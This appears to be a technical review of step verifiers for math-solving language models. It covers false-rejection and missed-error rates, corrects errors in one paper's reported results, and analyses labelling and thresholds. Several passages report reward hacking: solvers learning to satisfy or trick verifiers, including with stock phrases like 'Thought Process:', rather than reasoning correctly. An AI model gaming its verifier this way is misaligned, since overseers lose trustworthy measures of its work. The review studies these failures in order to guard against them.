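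Scores on these benchmarks also depend heavily on the test conditions. Sun and colleagues report 50.76% on MathVerse for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives it 82.9% with extended reasoning and 65.9% with very little. The lowest score might be partly due to the scoring program failing to read some answers. If so, a verifier could raise accuracy just by insisting on the right format, which this one is instructed to do.

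### Errors in the paper's account of its results

Sun and colleagues misread their own tables in several places. For example, they say that the 4B solver with the fine-tuned verifier scored 69.40% on MathVista, "significantly outperforming" the 68.75% of a 4B solver trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. This compares the first solver's algebra score with the second's geometry score. The solver trained by reinforcement learning did better in both subjects, by 70.11% to 69.40% in algebra and 68.75% to 67.79% in geometry.

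The same mistake hides the harm from the untrained verifier. The paper reports that this verifier raised the 8B solver's MathVista score from 67.31% to 69.75%, but again one figure is for geometry and the other is for algebra. The geometry score fell by 3.9 points and the algebra score rose by 5.7. The paper also describes the benefit of fine-tuning as consistent across all measures, although the algebra score dropped slightly with fine-tuning.

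### Accuracy after the solver was trained

Sun and colleagues next trained the solver by reinforcement learning while it worked with the fine-tuned verifier. Each complete exchange earned a reward of

$$R=0.8\,r_{\text{acc}}+0.1\left(1-\frac{N_{\text{fail}}}{T}\right)+0.1\,r_{\text{fmt}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 if the final answer is right, $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if it has the required format, and $N_{\text{fail}}$ is the number of the T steps that the verifier scored 0. The reward doesn't distinguish between correct and false rejections, so it also penalizes the solver for valid steps that the verifier rejects.

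On problems the solver has mastered, a false rejection can count as heavily in training as a wrong answer does on other problems, even though its penalty is much smaller. In a five-step solution, one false rejection lowers the reward from 1.00 to 0.98, whereas a wrong answer lowers it to 0.20. But the training method, GRPO, compares the rewards of eight attempts at the same problem and divides the differences by their standard deviation. If all eight answers are right and one attempt has a single false rejection, that attempt receives a signal of −2.65 and the others receive +0.38. The signals would be the same if there were no false rejections and one answer was wrong.

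This rewards the solver for avoiding valid steps that the verifier tends to reject. The measured α could then fall without any improvement in the verifier, because the verifier would be given fewer of these steps. Sun and colleagues report that a measure of hallucination fell during training, and they take this to confirm their theorem. If the measure counts the verifier's rejections, as the reward does, a solver that only learned to produce steps the verifier accepts would also lower it.

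In an appendix, they argue that the penalty teaches the solver to become independent. The solver should rely on the verifier only if this raises its chance of a right answer by more than 0.125/T, which is 2.5 percentage points for five steps. The argument assumes that the solver triggers a rejection by writing a doubtful step and avoids one by reasoning well, which is not true when the verifier rejects a valid step.

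Training raised accuracy more than adding a verifier had. For the 8B solver:

| Training and verifier | MathVerse | MathVista geometry | MathVista algebra | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, no verifier | 47.77 | 73.56 | 72.60 | 67.33 |
| Guided training, untrained verifier | 49.62 | 76.44 | 75.80 | 69.56 |
| Guided training, fine-tuned verifier | 51.07 | 77.88 | 76.51 | 72.11 |

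The fine-tuned verifier now led the untrained one by 0.7 to 2.6 points. Its lead was three questions on geometry and two on algebra.

Even this comparison may favour the fine-tuned verifier. The untrained verifier's scores all reappear in another table, where it guides "the final converged model". This suggests that the solver was trained with the fine-tuned verifier, and that Sun and colleagues swapped in the untrained one only for the test. A solver that has adapted to one verifier during training could do worse with another, even if both judge steps equally well.

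The tables also don't show how the guided solver performs alone, so some of the improvement may remain without the verifier. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, tested a solver alone, using a text-only Qwen model on hard mathematics problems. After training with a verifier's feedback, the solver's accuracy on its first attempt, before it received any feedback, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. The same amount of extra training without the verifier gave no improvement.

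### Other models as verifiers

Sun and colleagues also paired the 8B solver with larger and better-known models as verifiers:

| Verifier | MathVerse | MathVista geometry | MathVista algebra | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.55 | 79.33 | 78.65 | 65.00 |
| GPT-4o | 52.34 | 78.37 | 76.16 | 71.11 |
| Fine-tuned 8B | 51.07 | 77.88 | 76.51 | 72.11 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.84 | 77.88 | 76.87 | 66.00 |
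| QVQ-72B | 49.87 | 77.40 | 74.73 | 65.33 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 49.42 | 75.96 | 74.38 | 59.44 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 49.04 | 72.60 | 75.09 | 62.22 |

GPT-4o scored higher than the fine-tuned verifier on MathVerse, 52.34% to 51.07%, although the text cites these scores as evidence that the fine-tuned verifier outperforms GPT-4o. GPT-4o also did better on geometry. The fine-tuned verifier was ahead by one point on MMMU and by one question on algebra. Coming this close is still a good result for a model that is probably much smaller.

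The MMMU results stand out because five of these seven verifiers left the solver below the 67.33% it reached after ordinary training with no verifier. False rejections could explain this, particularly in subjects where the verifier is weaker than it is in geometry, but so could poor advice or a failure to end the exchange properly.

Sun and colleagues also used the solver as the verifier, taking copies saved at five points during its training. The solver's reasoning improved with training, but its usefulness as a verifier did not. MathVerse accuracy was 49.62% when the verifier was the copy from before training and 49.44% when it was the last copy. They conclude that checking and solving are separate abilities.

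That conclusion goes too far. One of the saved copies often found the flaw in a step but sent the stop marker in the same message, so the solver had no chance to fix it. This copy could recognise the error but could not manage the conversation, a skill that CoRe teaches through dialogues that all end correctly.

### Several ways to get the same improvement

In the same remark as the break-even inequality, Sun and colleagues write that their theorem describes the case "where α is minimized via SFT". No table or caption in the paper includes a measured value of α or δ, before or after fine-tuning.

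The accuracy scores can't fill the gap, because quite different changes in a verifier have the same effect. Take a solver with an ε of 10% that repairs every error the verifier catches, and let the damage probability d vary along with α and δ:

| Change in the verifier | α | δ | d | Valid steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 30% | 100% | 88% |
| Makes fewer false rejections | 7.8% | 30% | 100% | 90% |
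| Misses fewer errors | 10% | 10% | 100% | 90% |
| Gives less harmful advice | 10% | 30% | 78% | 90% |
| Accepts almost everything | 2% | 82% | 100% | 90% |

The rise from 88% to 90% alone isn't enough to tell which of the four cases happened. The last case is the awkward one for Sun and colleagues, because α has fallen but the verifier has become worse at finding errors, and accuracy is no higher than it would be without a verifier.

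CoRe might well push a verifier in that direction, because 94.7% of its steps are labeled valid. If the fine-tuned verifier learned that proportion, it would start from odds of about 18 to 1 that a step is valid. If it then noticed a feature ten times as common in wrong steps as in valid ones, it would put the chance of an error at 36% and accept the step. For a solver that gets 20% of its steps wrong, the actual chance would be 71%.

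Sun and colleagues also report that exchanges with the fine-tuned verifier usually took two or three turns, while the untrained one often got into long, circular arguments with the solver. Fewer false rejections would shorten exchanges, but so would a verifier that had become lenient or had just learned when to stop.

### Mistakes in the published exchanges

Sun and colleagues publish two failures of the fine-tuned system. In the first, the solver has to find the total number of baseballs in a picture of four buckets. The correct answer is 20. The solver gave 6 as the number in each bucket. The verifier accepted this and instructed it to multiply by 4, and the final answer was 24.

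In the published exchange, the solver gave the wrong count and the verifier accepted it, so this was a missed error, which the verifier's advice then carried into the final answer. This doesn't match the paper's account, in which the verifier invented a visual detail and forced a solver that might have been right into an error.

The exchange does seem to contain a false rejection, but it comes earlier. The solver's instructions required it to start with a restatement and a question, so it noted the four buckets and asked how many balls were in each. The verifier scored this 0 because the solver hadn't counted anything yet, although the scoring rule penalises only invented, unsupported or incorrect content. I doubt that this rejection caused the wrong answer, since the solver had to count the balls eventually.

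The second failure is a clear false rejection. A circle's diameter CD passes through the midpoint of a chord EF, the angle DCF is 20°, and the solver must find the angle EOD at the centre. The solver correctly derived 40°. The verifier objected that EOD was not directly equal to FOD, but then explained that the two arcs were equal and that EOD was twice 20°, which also gives 40°. The solver identified this as support for its answer, derived 40° again and kept it.

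That rejection added text but did not reduce accuracy, so d was zero in this case. During training, rejecting one of the two steps would also have lowered the solver's reward by 0.05, even though the solution was right from the start.

An untrained verifier did more damage in another published exchange. The solver had to find angle BDC in a circle where two chords cross at E at an angle of 110°. It sensibly wrote that a rule about angles at the centre might not apply, because E was not necessarily the centre. The verifier scored this 0, wrote that the solver was overcomplicating the problem, and suggested halving 110°. The solver did so and answered 55°, but the answer key gives 35°.

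With the fine-tuned verifier, the solver got the same problem right, but it had already chosen 35° in its first message, based on a theorem that doesn't exist. The verifier commented that the theorem was hallucinated but gave the step a score of 1. The solver thanked the verifier for the correction and rewrote the argument without changing the answer.

That mismatch makes α and δ harder to define for this system, because the verifier identified an error in its comment but missed it in its score. The solver responds to the comment, while the training reward uses only the score, so a measurement would need to treat the two separately.

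### Separating the verdict from the advice

Wu and Raghunathan tested whether better advice alone raises accuracy. They replaced their verifier's verdicts with the true ones, so that it never rejected a right answer or accepted a wrong one, and changed only the advice that came with each rejection. The solver revised its answer for up to 20 rounds, on problems that it originally solved less than 20% of the time.

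The baseline comment only told the solver that its solution appeared to be incorrect. Comments from an untrained verifier raised final accuracy by 5.2 percentage points over this baseline, and comments from a trained one added another 3.2. Both error rates were zero throughout, so the improvement must have come from a higher repair probability r. Fine-tuning could also have raised r for the verifier of Sun and colleagues, whose training data contained far more words of advice than scores.

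However, SFT may not improve advice. When Wu and Raghunathan used SFT to train their verifier on comments written with access to the correct solution, accuracy did not improve. The trained verifier in their experiment learned from the same kind of comments by a different method.

Measuring α directly would not have taken much work. Sun and colleagues could have kept a few hundred of CoRe's nearly 25,000 steps labelled valid out of the training data, had people check the labels, and counted how many steps each verifier rejected. If fine-tuning cut α from 10% to 5%, a test with about 435 valid steps for each verifier would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A similar count on wrong steps would have shown whether fine-tuning had also raised δ.

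## Which training data lower a verifier's false rejections, and which raise them?

A verifier learns to reject sound steps when its training labels mark them as bad because of earlier errors. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* by training a verifier on different labels for the same kind of solutions. Their method, Self-Step Rejection, adds a small set of trainable weights to the solver so it can judge its own next step. The labels are based on how often the solver goes on to succeed, whereas CoRe's were based on GPT-4o's judgment of each step.

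### Why a single step is hard to label

Recoverability is the probability that the solver, continuing from a given point, reaches the right final answer. It differs from validity because a wrong step that the solver usually corrects leaves recoverability high, while a valid step that leads to a dead end lowers it. To estimate recoverability, Xiong and colleagues ran the solver to the end several times from the same point and counted the right answers.

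The obvious way to label a step is to compare recoverability before and after it, but most of the changes are too small to measure. For a success rate near μ, detecting a change of Δ takes about

$$n\approx\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\mu(1-\mu)}{\Delta^2}$$

continuations at each of the two points. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the change. In one solution by Qwen3-14B, the average step lowered recoverability by about 0.05. At a success rate of 50%, detecting a change that small takes about 1,600 continuations before the step and 1,600 after it. With 16 at each point, the same formula gives a detectable change of about 0.5. Across three solvers, 16 continuations were enough to resolve only 2.3% to 24.0% of the changes between neighbouring steps.

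Small losses add up, however. In the Qwen solution, recoverability fell from 89% to 19% even though no single step caused a statistically clear drop. Xiong and colleagues therefore compare recoverability at each point with its value at the start of the problem instead of its value at the previous step.

### Rejecting only the first clear fall

The labels are made as follows:

1. Estimate recoverability at the start of the problem and draw a line 30% below it. If the starting value is 90%, the line is at 63%.
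2. After each step, run 8 continuations. If the result is too close to the line, run more, up to 16.
3. Label the step "accept" if recoverability is clearly above the line.
4. Label the first step that is clearly below the line "reject", and stop there.
5. Leave out uncertain steps and everything after the rejected step.

A step that comes after an error may be sound and still have low recoverability because of the earlier error. Leaving such steps out of the training data keeps the verifier from learning to treat them as errors.

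"Clearly" means by more than one standard error, which is a loose standard. If the starting value of 90% is exact, a step gets an "accept" when seven or eight of the first eight continuations reach the right answer, and a "reject" when three or fewer do. A step that leaves the true recoverability at 70%, above the line, would still get a "reject" 6% of the time at this first check.

Xiong and colleagues add two kinds of training. Near the fall, they draw several candidates for the same step and train the verifier to score those that keep the problem recoverable above those that don't. They call these same-prefix pairs because the candidates share all the preceding text. They then use reinforcement learning to favour the accept and reject decisions made in attempts that reached the right answer. The training set has 1,004 competition mathematics problems, and each "step" is a stretch of up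 to 2,048 tokens, which can contain many lines of reasoning.

When the trained verifier rejects a step, the solver draws a new one from the same starting point. It gets up to eight attempts per step and twelve rejections per problem. If the verifier rejects all eight, the system keeps the one with the highest score.

### What the method achieved

The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition problems. The cost column shows the amount of text generated relative to a single attempt by the solver alone.

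| Solver | Alone | Self-Step Rejection | Cost | Random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5% | 64.6% | 1.21× | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.1% | 30.5% | 1.40× | 20.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7% | 66.8% | 1.28× | 60.3% |

Accuracy rose on all five sets for all three solvers. At best, methods that generate eight complete solutions and then vote or choose among them scored 0.5 to 3.8 points higher, but they produced seven to eight times as much text as a single attempt.

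Random rejection discards steps regardless of their content, so on average it should barely change accuracy. Accuracy stayed about the same for Qwen, fell by 4.2 points for the DeepSeek model, and rose by 3.6 for gpt-oss. Differences of that size are probably noise. Xiong and colleagues may also have run this control on only 30 problems from each of the two 100-problem sets, since all its scores on those sets are multiples of one thirtieth.

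The comparisons between versions of the training are more useful. All of them used Qwen3-14B:

| Training | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 54.5% | 1.00× |
| Full method | 64.6% | 1.21× |
| Every step below the line labelled "reject" | 57.1% | 1.62× |
| No same-prefix pairs | 58.5% | 1.14× |
| No reinforcement learning | 60.0% | 1.12× |

Labelling every step below the cutoff as "reject" did the most harm, lowering accuracy by 7.5 points and raising the extra text from 21% to 62%. Xiong and colleagues don't report α for either version, but these results are consistent with a verifier that rejects many more steps, including sound ones that follow an earlier mistake, where redrawing doesn't help.

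Removing the pairs led to a 6.1-point drop. Without them, a verifier can appear accurate by learning which problems are hard or how far into a solution a step comes. Neither helps it choose between two candidates for the same step, which is the only choice it makes when a step is redrawn.

Accuracy also depended on step length. It was about 54.5% with steps of 256 or 512 tokens, the same as without a verifier, and about ten points higher with steps of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. Xiong and colleagues suggest that short steps force too many decisions and that very long ones delay them.

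### More rejections than clearly bad steps

The verifier seems to reject more steps than it needs to. Xiong and colleagues set it to reject 17.8% of candidate steps, but it rejected 21.0% when used with Qwen. In a separate measurement, only 11.0% of Qwen's candidates were clearly less recoverable than the best alternative for the same step. If the 21.0% and 11.0% figures described the same candidates, at least 10 of every 21 rejected steps would not have been clearly less recoverable than the best alternative.

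At most 11 of 21 rejections would then be correct, so almost no gain would be possible under the simple break-even rule for revision. But the solver redraws rejected steps instead of revising them, so the verifier could still raise accuracy by ten points.

The two figures come from different samples, though, so they can't be combined into a false rejection rate. The 17.8% is how often an idealised verifier with access to the true outcomes rejected steps while the solver was working. The 11.0% comes from sets of candidates drawn from fixed points, and it counts only differences large enough to distinguish from noise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 21%, so at the upper end every rejection could have been correct. Xiong and colleagues show the precision of the rejections in a chart but don't state the value.

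The test of different rejection rates is better evidence that extra rejections do little harm here. Raising the target rejection rate from 17.8% to 30% left accuracy almost unchanged, at 64.7%, while compute rose from 1.21 to 1.37 times that of a single attempt.

One published example also shows why rejecting a valid step can help. While counting the ways to fill a grid under sudoku-like rules, Qwen restated the task as a matching problem, which was valid but didn't produce the count. The verifier rejected this step, and the next candidate derived the number that the solution needed. The rejection was probably false by the definition of α used so far, but it may have been the right decision when judged by recoverability.

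### The mix of labels

A capable solver writes mostly valid steps, so most labels gathered from its work will be "accept". A verifier trained on a share q of valid examples takes that share as its starting assumption. If it weighs the evidence correctly, it accepts a step when the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the observed features are in valid steps than in wrong ones, exceeds

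$$\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

A verifier trained on equal numbers of valid and wrong examples accepts any step that looks more valid than wrong. With a higher share of valid examples, it rejects a step only on stronger evidence of an error.

Suppose a solver gets 10% of its steps wrong and a verifier scores each step. The scores of valid and wrong steps follow bell curves whose means are two standard deviations apart. When the solver revises, it repairs every error the verifier catches and spoils every valid step the verifier rejects.

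| Valid share in training | α | δ | Valid steps, revision | Valid steps, redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37.9% | 4.5% | 65.4% | 99.2% |
| 50% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 97.9% |
| 90% | 1.8% | 53.9% | 93.0% | 94.2% |
| 94.7% (as in CoRe) | 0.7% | 67.1% | 92.6% | 93.0% |

The verifier distinguishes valid steps from wrong ones equally well in every row. For revision, the best share of valid examples in the training set is 90%, which matches the solver's own output, and a balanced training set makes the system worse than having no verifier. For redrawing, accuracy is highest with mostly wrong examples, though the system then needs about 1.8 draws per step. A low α can therefore result solely from a high share of "accept" labels. Developers can offset an unbalanced training set by giving the rarer label more weight, as Xiong and colleagues did.

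Training a verifier on examples of wrong answers can sharply reduce the number of errors it misses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of imperfect verifiers, including several on short strings, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, that can trick a language model into approving an empty answer. In one study, fine-tuning a verifier on such strings cut the average number of wrong acceptances during a solver's training from 655 to 42. In another, training on incomplete answers labelled "incorrect" reduced acceptance of the known strings to 0.1%. The survey doesn't report how many correct answers these stricter verifiers rejected.

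### When the labels are wrong

Mistaken labels also change how strict a verifier is if they affect mostly valid steps or mostly wrong ones. Suppose 20% of valid steps, chosen at random, are labeled "reject". For a step with a true probability p of being valid, the verifier then learns 0.8p. It accepts the step only when 0.8p exceeds 50%, so p must exceed 62.5%. If valid and wrong steps are mislabeled equally often, the cut-off stays at 50%, although the training data become less informative.

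Automatic labels often err in one direction. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 16.4% of the model answers labelled wrong were right. Some reference answers were incomplete, and in other cases the program that compared answers treated equivalent ones as different. A verifier trained on these labels would learn to reject correct answers. People make labelling mistakes too. According to the survey, about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a widely used set of human judgments on reasoning steps, are wrong.

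More data won't fix errors that follow a pattern. In the study of wrong answers, researchers trained a solver using a model's own mistakes as some or all of the reference answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A statistical correction designed for random errors failed even when the researchers gave it the true error rate, and only rechecking the labels helped.

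### Penalising invented flaws

A verifier makes a false rejection when it reports a nonexistent flaw in a valid proof. If it reports one in a faulty proof, its verdict is still right, but its comment directs the solver to the wrong place. *DeepSeekMath-V2* addresses the second case. Its verifier lists a proof's problems and scores the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier was originally rewarded for matching a human expert's score, so it could earn the full reward on a faulty proof while listing flaws that didn't exist.

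The remedy, meta-verification, uses another model to judge the verifier's report. The researchers trained this model on experts' ratings of whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score supported by invented flaws earned a smaller reward. The meta-verifier's average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same.

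That result is evidence that the comments improved, but it doesn't show that α fell. If the solver revises its proof after reading the comments, better comments should mainly raise the repair probability r. The rating may also overstate the improvement, because the meta-verifier both supplied the reward and measured the result.

Meta-verification could still lower α through the labels it helps produce. To find subtle errors in a new proof, the researchers run the verifier many times. If it reports a nonexistent flaw in 5% of its readings of a valid proof, 64 readings have a 96% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so labelling a proof faulty after any objection would mislabel nearly every valid proof. *DeepSeekMath-V2* counts an objection only if a majority of meta-verifications confirm it, and requires several confirmed reports before giving a proof a low score. A proof with no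 confirmed flaw gets full marks, and unclear cases are discarded or sent to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

The final system's proofs of the competition problems it fully solved each passed all 64 checks. If the checks were independent and each wrongly rejected a valid proof 5% of the time (α = 5%), a valid proof would pass all 64 only 4% of the time. With an α of 1%, it would pass them all 53% of the time. But the system kept revising its proofs until one passed or it ran out of rounds, so these proofs were partly selected for being easy to accept.

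### Teaching a verifier to recognise correct answers

Rule-based checkers have a more basic problem, because they reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. In one example from *TinyV*, the reference answer was "any odd number of participants" and the solver wrote "odd". Two large language models reviewed 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and agreed that 87,000 were correct, which is the 38.5% quoted earlier.

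The researchers used these verdicts, along with artificial variations on correct answers, to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They chose 159,000 examples, half correct and half wrong, from 638,000 labelled ones. The model reads an answer only after the rule-based checker has rejected it, so it can accept correct answers that the checker rejected but can't reject any that the checker accepted. Adding the model can therefore lower α or leave it unchanged, but it can't lower δ.

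Training on a balanced set makes the model lenient when it judges rejected answers. When the evidence is neutral, it estimates a 50% chance that a rejected answer is correct, well above the true share in the original collection. The labels for correct answers look reliable, since a manual review found only one mistake in 200. That review didn't cover the answers labelled wrong, some of which could be correct answers that the language models missed.

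In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a family of verifiers to replace the rules. They collected answers from 19 language models on 24 sets of questions, had GPT-4o label each answer twice, and asked people to settle disagreements and check the harder mathematics. They also rewrote each mathematical answer in several equivalent forms, so that the verifier would learn not to reject an answer because of its notation. The final training set had 43,204 examples.

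They report accuracy and F1, a score that combines precision with the share of correct answers accepted. Together, the two determine how many answers a checker rightly accepted. If A is accuracy and F is F1, that share is F(1−A)/(2(1−F)). Comparing all the checkers then puts narrow limits on α and δ, assuming that they judged the same answers. These are the results for mathematics:

| Checker | α, familiar questions | δ, familiar questions | α, new questions | δ, new questions |
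|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | 27–29% | 1–3% | 45–49% | 2–4% |
| CompassJudger 32B (general judge) | 3–6% | 24–25% | 3–10% | 17–18% |
| xVerify 0.5B | 6–9% | 3–5% | 20–25% | 3–5% |
| xVerify 7B | 2–5% | 3–5% | 7–14% | 3–5% |

"Familiar" questions come from the same sets as the training data, and "new" ones from other sets. On familiar questions, the rules and the general judge were about equally accurate, at 86.7% and 84.3%, but they made opposite mistakes. The 7-billion-parameter xVerify model made few errors of either kind. The comparison probably overstates its advantage, because the test answers included the same sorts of rewriting as its training data.

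A verifier fine-tuned on one set of questions may reject more correct answers on another, even if its overall accuracy looks stable. On new questions, the smallest xVerify model's α roughly tripled, while its accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.9%. Only about a fifth of those answers were correct, so the extra false rejections had little effect on accuracy. The larger model's α also rose, but δ hardly changed for either model.

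### Does better checking make a better solver?

A large drop in false rejections can produce a small gain in accuracy when the verifier's verdicts serve as rewards. *TinyV* trained a Qwen model and a version of it specialised in mathematics, comparing rewards from the rules alone with rewards from the rules plus the small model. Adding the small model raised average accuracy by 2.6 and 2.8 points and made each training step about 6% longer.

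Most of that gain came from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark that the researchers built from questions whose correct answers the rules had rejected. Accuracy there rose by 10.0 and 6.4 points. On the other three benchmarks, the average gains were 0.2 and 1.6 points. Those three used the same kind of rules for scoring, which may have marked correct answers in unusual formats as wrong. Only the solver trained with the small model had been rewarded for writing such answers.

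xVerify produced an even smaller gain. Gupta and Joshi report that replacing Math-Verify with xVerify as the reward improved the solver by only 0.8 points, although xVerify is a far more accurate classifier.

Part of the explanation lies in how reinforcement learning uses the reward. If the verifier's errors are random, the average reward is δ for a wrong answer and 1−α for a correct one. Training compares attempts at the same problem, so only the difference between them counts:

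$$1-\alpha-\delta.$$

This quantity also determines whether redrawing helps. On the familiar questions, it is about 0.70 for Math-Verify and 0.93 for the larger xVerify model. Both values are well above zero, so rewards from either verifier push the solver toward correct answers, and Math-Verify's weaker signal mainly slows learning. Gupta and Joshi find this pattern in several studies of random errors. In one, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. If training stops after a fixed number of steps, slower learning can still leave the solver less accurate.

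False rejections do the most damage when they cover every correct attempt at a problem, because the solver learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts receive the same reward. Early in training, the rules in the *TinyV* study accepted no attempts on about 50% of problems, whereas the language models accepted none on 35%. The difference shrank later, as the solver improved and the rules accepted at least one attempt on more problems.

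A more accurate verifier can also be easier to exploit, because the solver can produce answers unlike the ordinary ones in the verifier's test set. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run with a language model as verifier in which 94% of the solver's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which a rule-based checker would have rejected. In another study, a verifier fine-tuned to write out its reasoning rewarded wrong answers that the solver had learned to produce. Replacing rules with a model can lower α on the test set but raise δ during training.

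How a system uses the verifier matters too. In *STRIDE*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and a verifier together, giving the verifier's comments to the solver as text. They compared this system with TANGO, an earlier one that turns the verifier's comments into numerical rewards. The two verifiers had almost the same F1 throughout training, but STRIDE's solver averaged 51.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 46.1% for TANGO's.

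Zhang and colleagues use the verifier's comments only after the solver has given a wrong final answer. The solver then restarts from the step the verifier rejected and from each step before it, and earns a reward only if it reaches the right answer. If the rejected step was valid, the comment may mislead one of these attempts, but the others start from earlier points and don't depend on it. Even with an untrained verifier, the solver reached 75.2% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 74.6% without one. It reached 84.6% with a verifier that kept learning alongside it.

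## How strict should a verifier be?

A verifier should be strict when a rejected step is easy to replace, and lenient when the solver is likely to introduce errors into valid steps while revising them. Training sets a verifier's default strictness, but developers can change it afterwards, usually by adjusting the score threshold for acceptance.

### From a score to a decision

When a system accepts every step that scores above a threshold, raising the threshold lowers δ but raises α. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of valid steps accepted, 1−α, against the share of wrong steps accepted, δ, for every possible threshold. It runs from the corner where the verifier rejects everything to the corner where it accepts everything. A verifier that guesses at random stays on the diagonal between them.

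The area under the curve summarises how well the scores separate valid from wrong work. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines it as the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%. In the earlier example with two bell curves, the area is 92%. The four verifiers in that example are four points on a single curve, and changing the threshold only moves a verifier along it.

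Both break-even rules are straight lines on this graph, and they meet at the corner where the verifier accepts everything and so changes nothing. Redrawing until the verifier accepts a step raises accuracy for any verifier above the diagonal. Simple revision raises accuracy only for verifiers above a much flatter line, with a slope of ε/(1−ε), or 1/9 for a solver with ε = 10%. Only very lenient or very accurate verifiers lie above that line.

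Researchers often choose a threshold without considering what follows a rejection. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), for example, tries a range of thresholds and keeps the one with the highest F1 on validation data. This is reasonable for comparing verifiers on a benchmark, but the best threshold for a working system may be quite different.

### Two rules for a single step

Let q be the probability that a step is wrong, given all the verifier's information about it. The two rules below are derived here and are not published results.

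If a rejection leads to revision, accepting the step leaves it valid with probability 1−q. Rejecting it gives a valid step with probability (1−q)(1−d) + qr, where r and d are the repair and damage probabilities. Rejection is better when qr > (1−q)d, or

$$q>\frac{d}{r+d}.$$

If rejection repairs 60% of wrong steps (r) and spoils 30% of right ones (d), the system should reject a step when its chance of being wrong exceeds 33%. The threshold is 50% if r and d are both 100%, as Sun and colleagues assume. It is 77% for the small Qwen model that repaired 12.5% of its wrong answers and lost 41.8% of its right ones.

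If a rejection instead leads to one fresh draw that nobody checks, the new step is valid with probability 1−ε. Let c be the cost of the draw in accuracy units, meaning the accuracy that the same computation would add elsewhere. Rejection is better when 1−ε−c > 1−q, or

$$q>\varepsilon+c.$$

If a solver gets 10% of its steps wrong (ε = 10%) and each new draw carries a penalty of 2 percentage points, the system should replace a step when its probability of being wrong exceeds 12%. If there is no penalty, the system should replace any step that is more likely to be wrong than the solver's average step.

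The table shows three thresholds for the bell-curve verifier, with an ε of 10% and free draws. Without a verifier, 90% of steps are valid.

| Reject when q exceeds | α | δ | Valid steps, revision (r = 60%, d = 30%) | Valid steps, revision (small Qwen model) | Valid steps, one fresh draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 90.8% | 85.1% | 96.1% |
| 33% | 4.0% | 40.2% | 92.5% | 89.2% | 95.0% |
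| 77% | 0.3% | 75.9% | 91.4% | 90.2% | 92.1% |

Each of the three thresholds is best in a different column. The strictest gives the highest accuracy when the system samples a new answer, but it lowers the Qwen model's accuracy by 5 points when the model has to revise its answer. The most lenient catches only a quarter of errors, yet it is the only one that improves the Qwen model's accuracy on revision.

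If the verifier also checks the replacement, it is worth more than 1−ε, and the threshold should be lower still. If the system submits nothing after a rejection, as in Iyengar's test with single software patches, rejecting an answer can help only if wrong answers carry a penalty.

### When is a score a probability?

Both rules compare q with a number, so they need calibrated scores. Of the steps that a calibrated verifier gives a 20% chance of being wrong, 20% are wrong. A good ROC curve doesn't guarantee calibration. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that transforming the scores can change their calibration without changing their ranking. It also finds that leading step verifiers often overestimate the chance that a solution will succeed.

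The errors can be large. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a reward model was trained on 26 million comparisons between answers. When it predicted a 90% chance that an answer was correct, the true rate was 47%. A system that trusted this score would put q, the chance that the answer is wrong, at 10% and accept the answer under a threshold of 12% or 33%. It should reject the answer under both thresholds, because the true q is 53%.

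A small number of labels can be enough to correct this. The same paper used 100 labelled examples to reduce another model's calibration error on steps (the average gap between predicted and actual rates) from 7.3 to 1.1 percentage points. The correction also carried over from one subject to another, except to programming.

Calibration also depends on the solver. If a better solver halves ε from 10% to 5% and its errors look the same as before, a step whose q was 50% now has a q of 32%. That is below the 33% threshold, so the system should now accept the step, although neither the step nor the verifier has changed.

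Iyengar shows that a new solver can shift the scores too. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters more often than those from one with 8 billion. When Iyengar reset each threshold so that 90% of each solver's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, about what chance would give. Some of the rise in missed errors with stronger solvers may therefore come from an outdated threshold, at least for verifiers that return scores (unit tests have no threshold to reset).

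### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger check

A single threshold forces a decision even when the verifier has little idea whether an answer is right. Kiyani and colleagues, whose system sends such cases to a stronger check, also work out where its two cut-offs should be. Let w be the calibrated probability that an answer is right. Measure costs in units of one strong check, and let A be the cost of a wrong acceptance and B the cost of a false rejection. The expected costs are then:

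- A(1−w) for accepting the answer.
- Bw for rejecting it.
- 1 for running the strong check, which they treat as always right.

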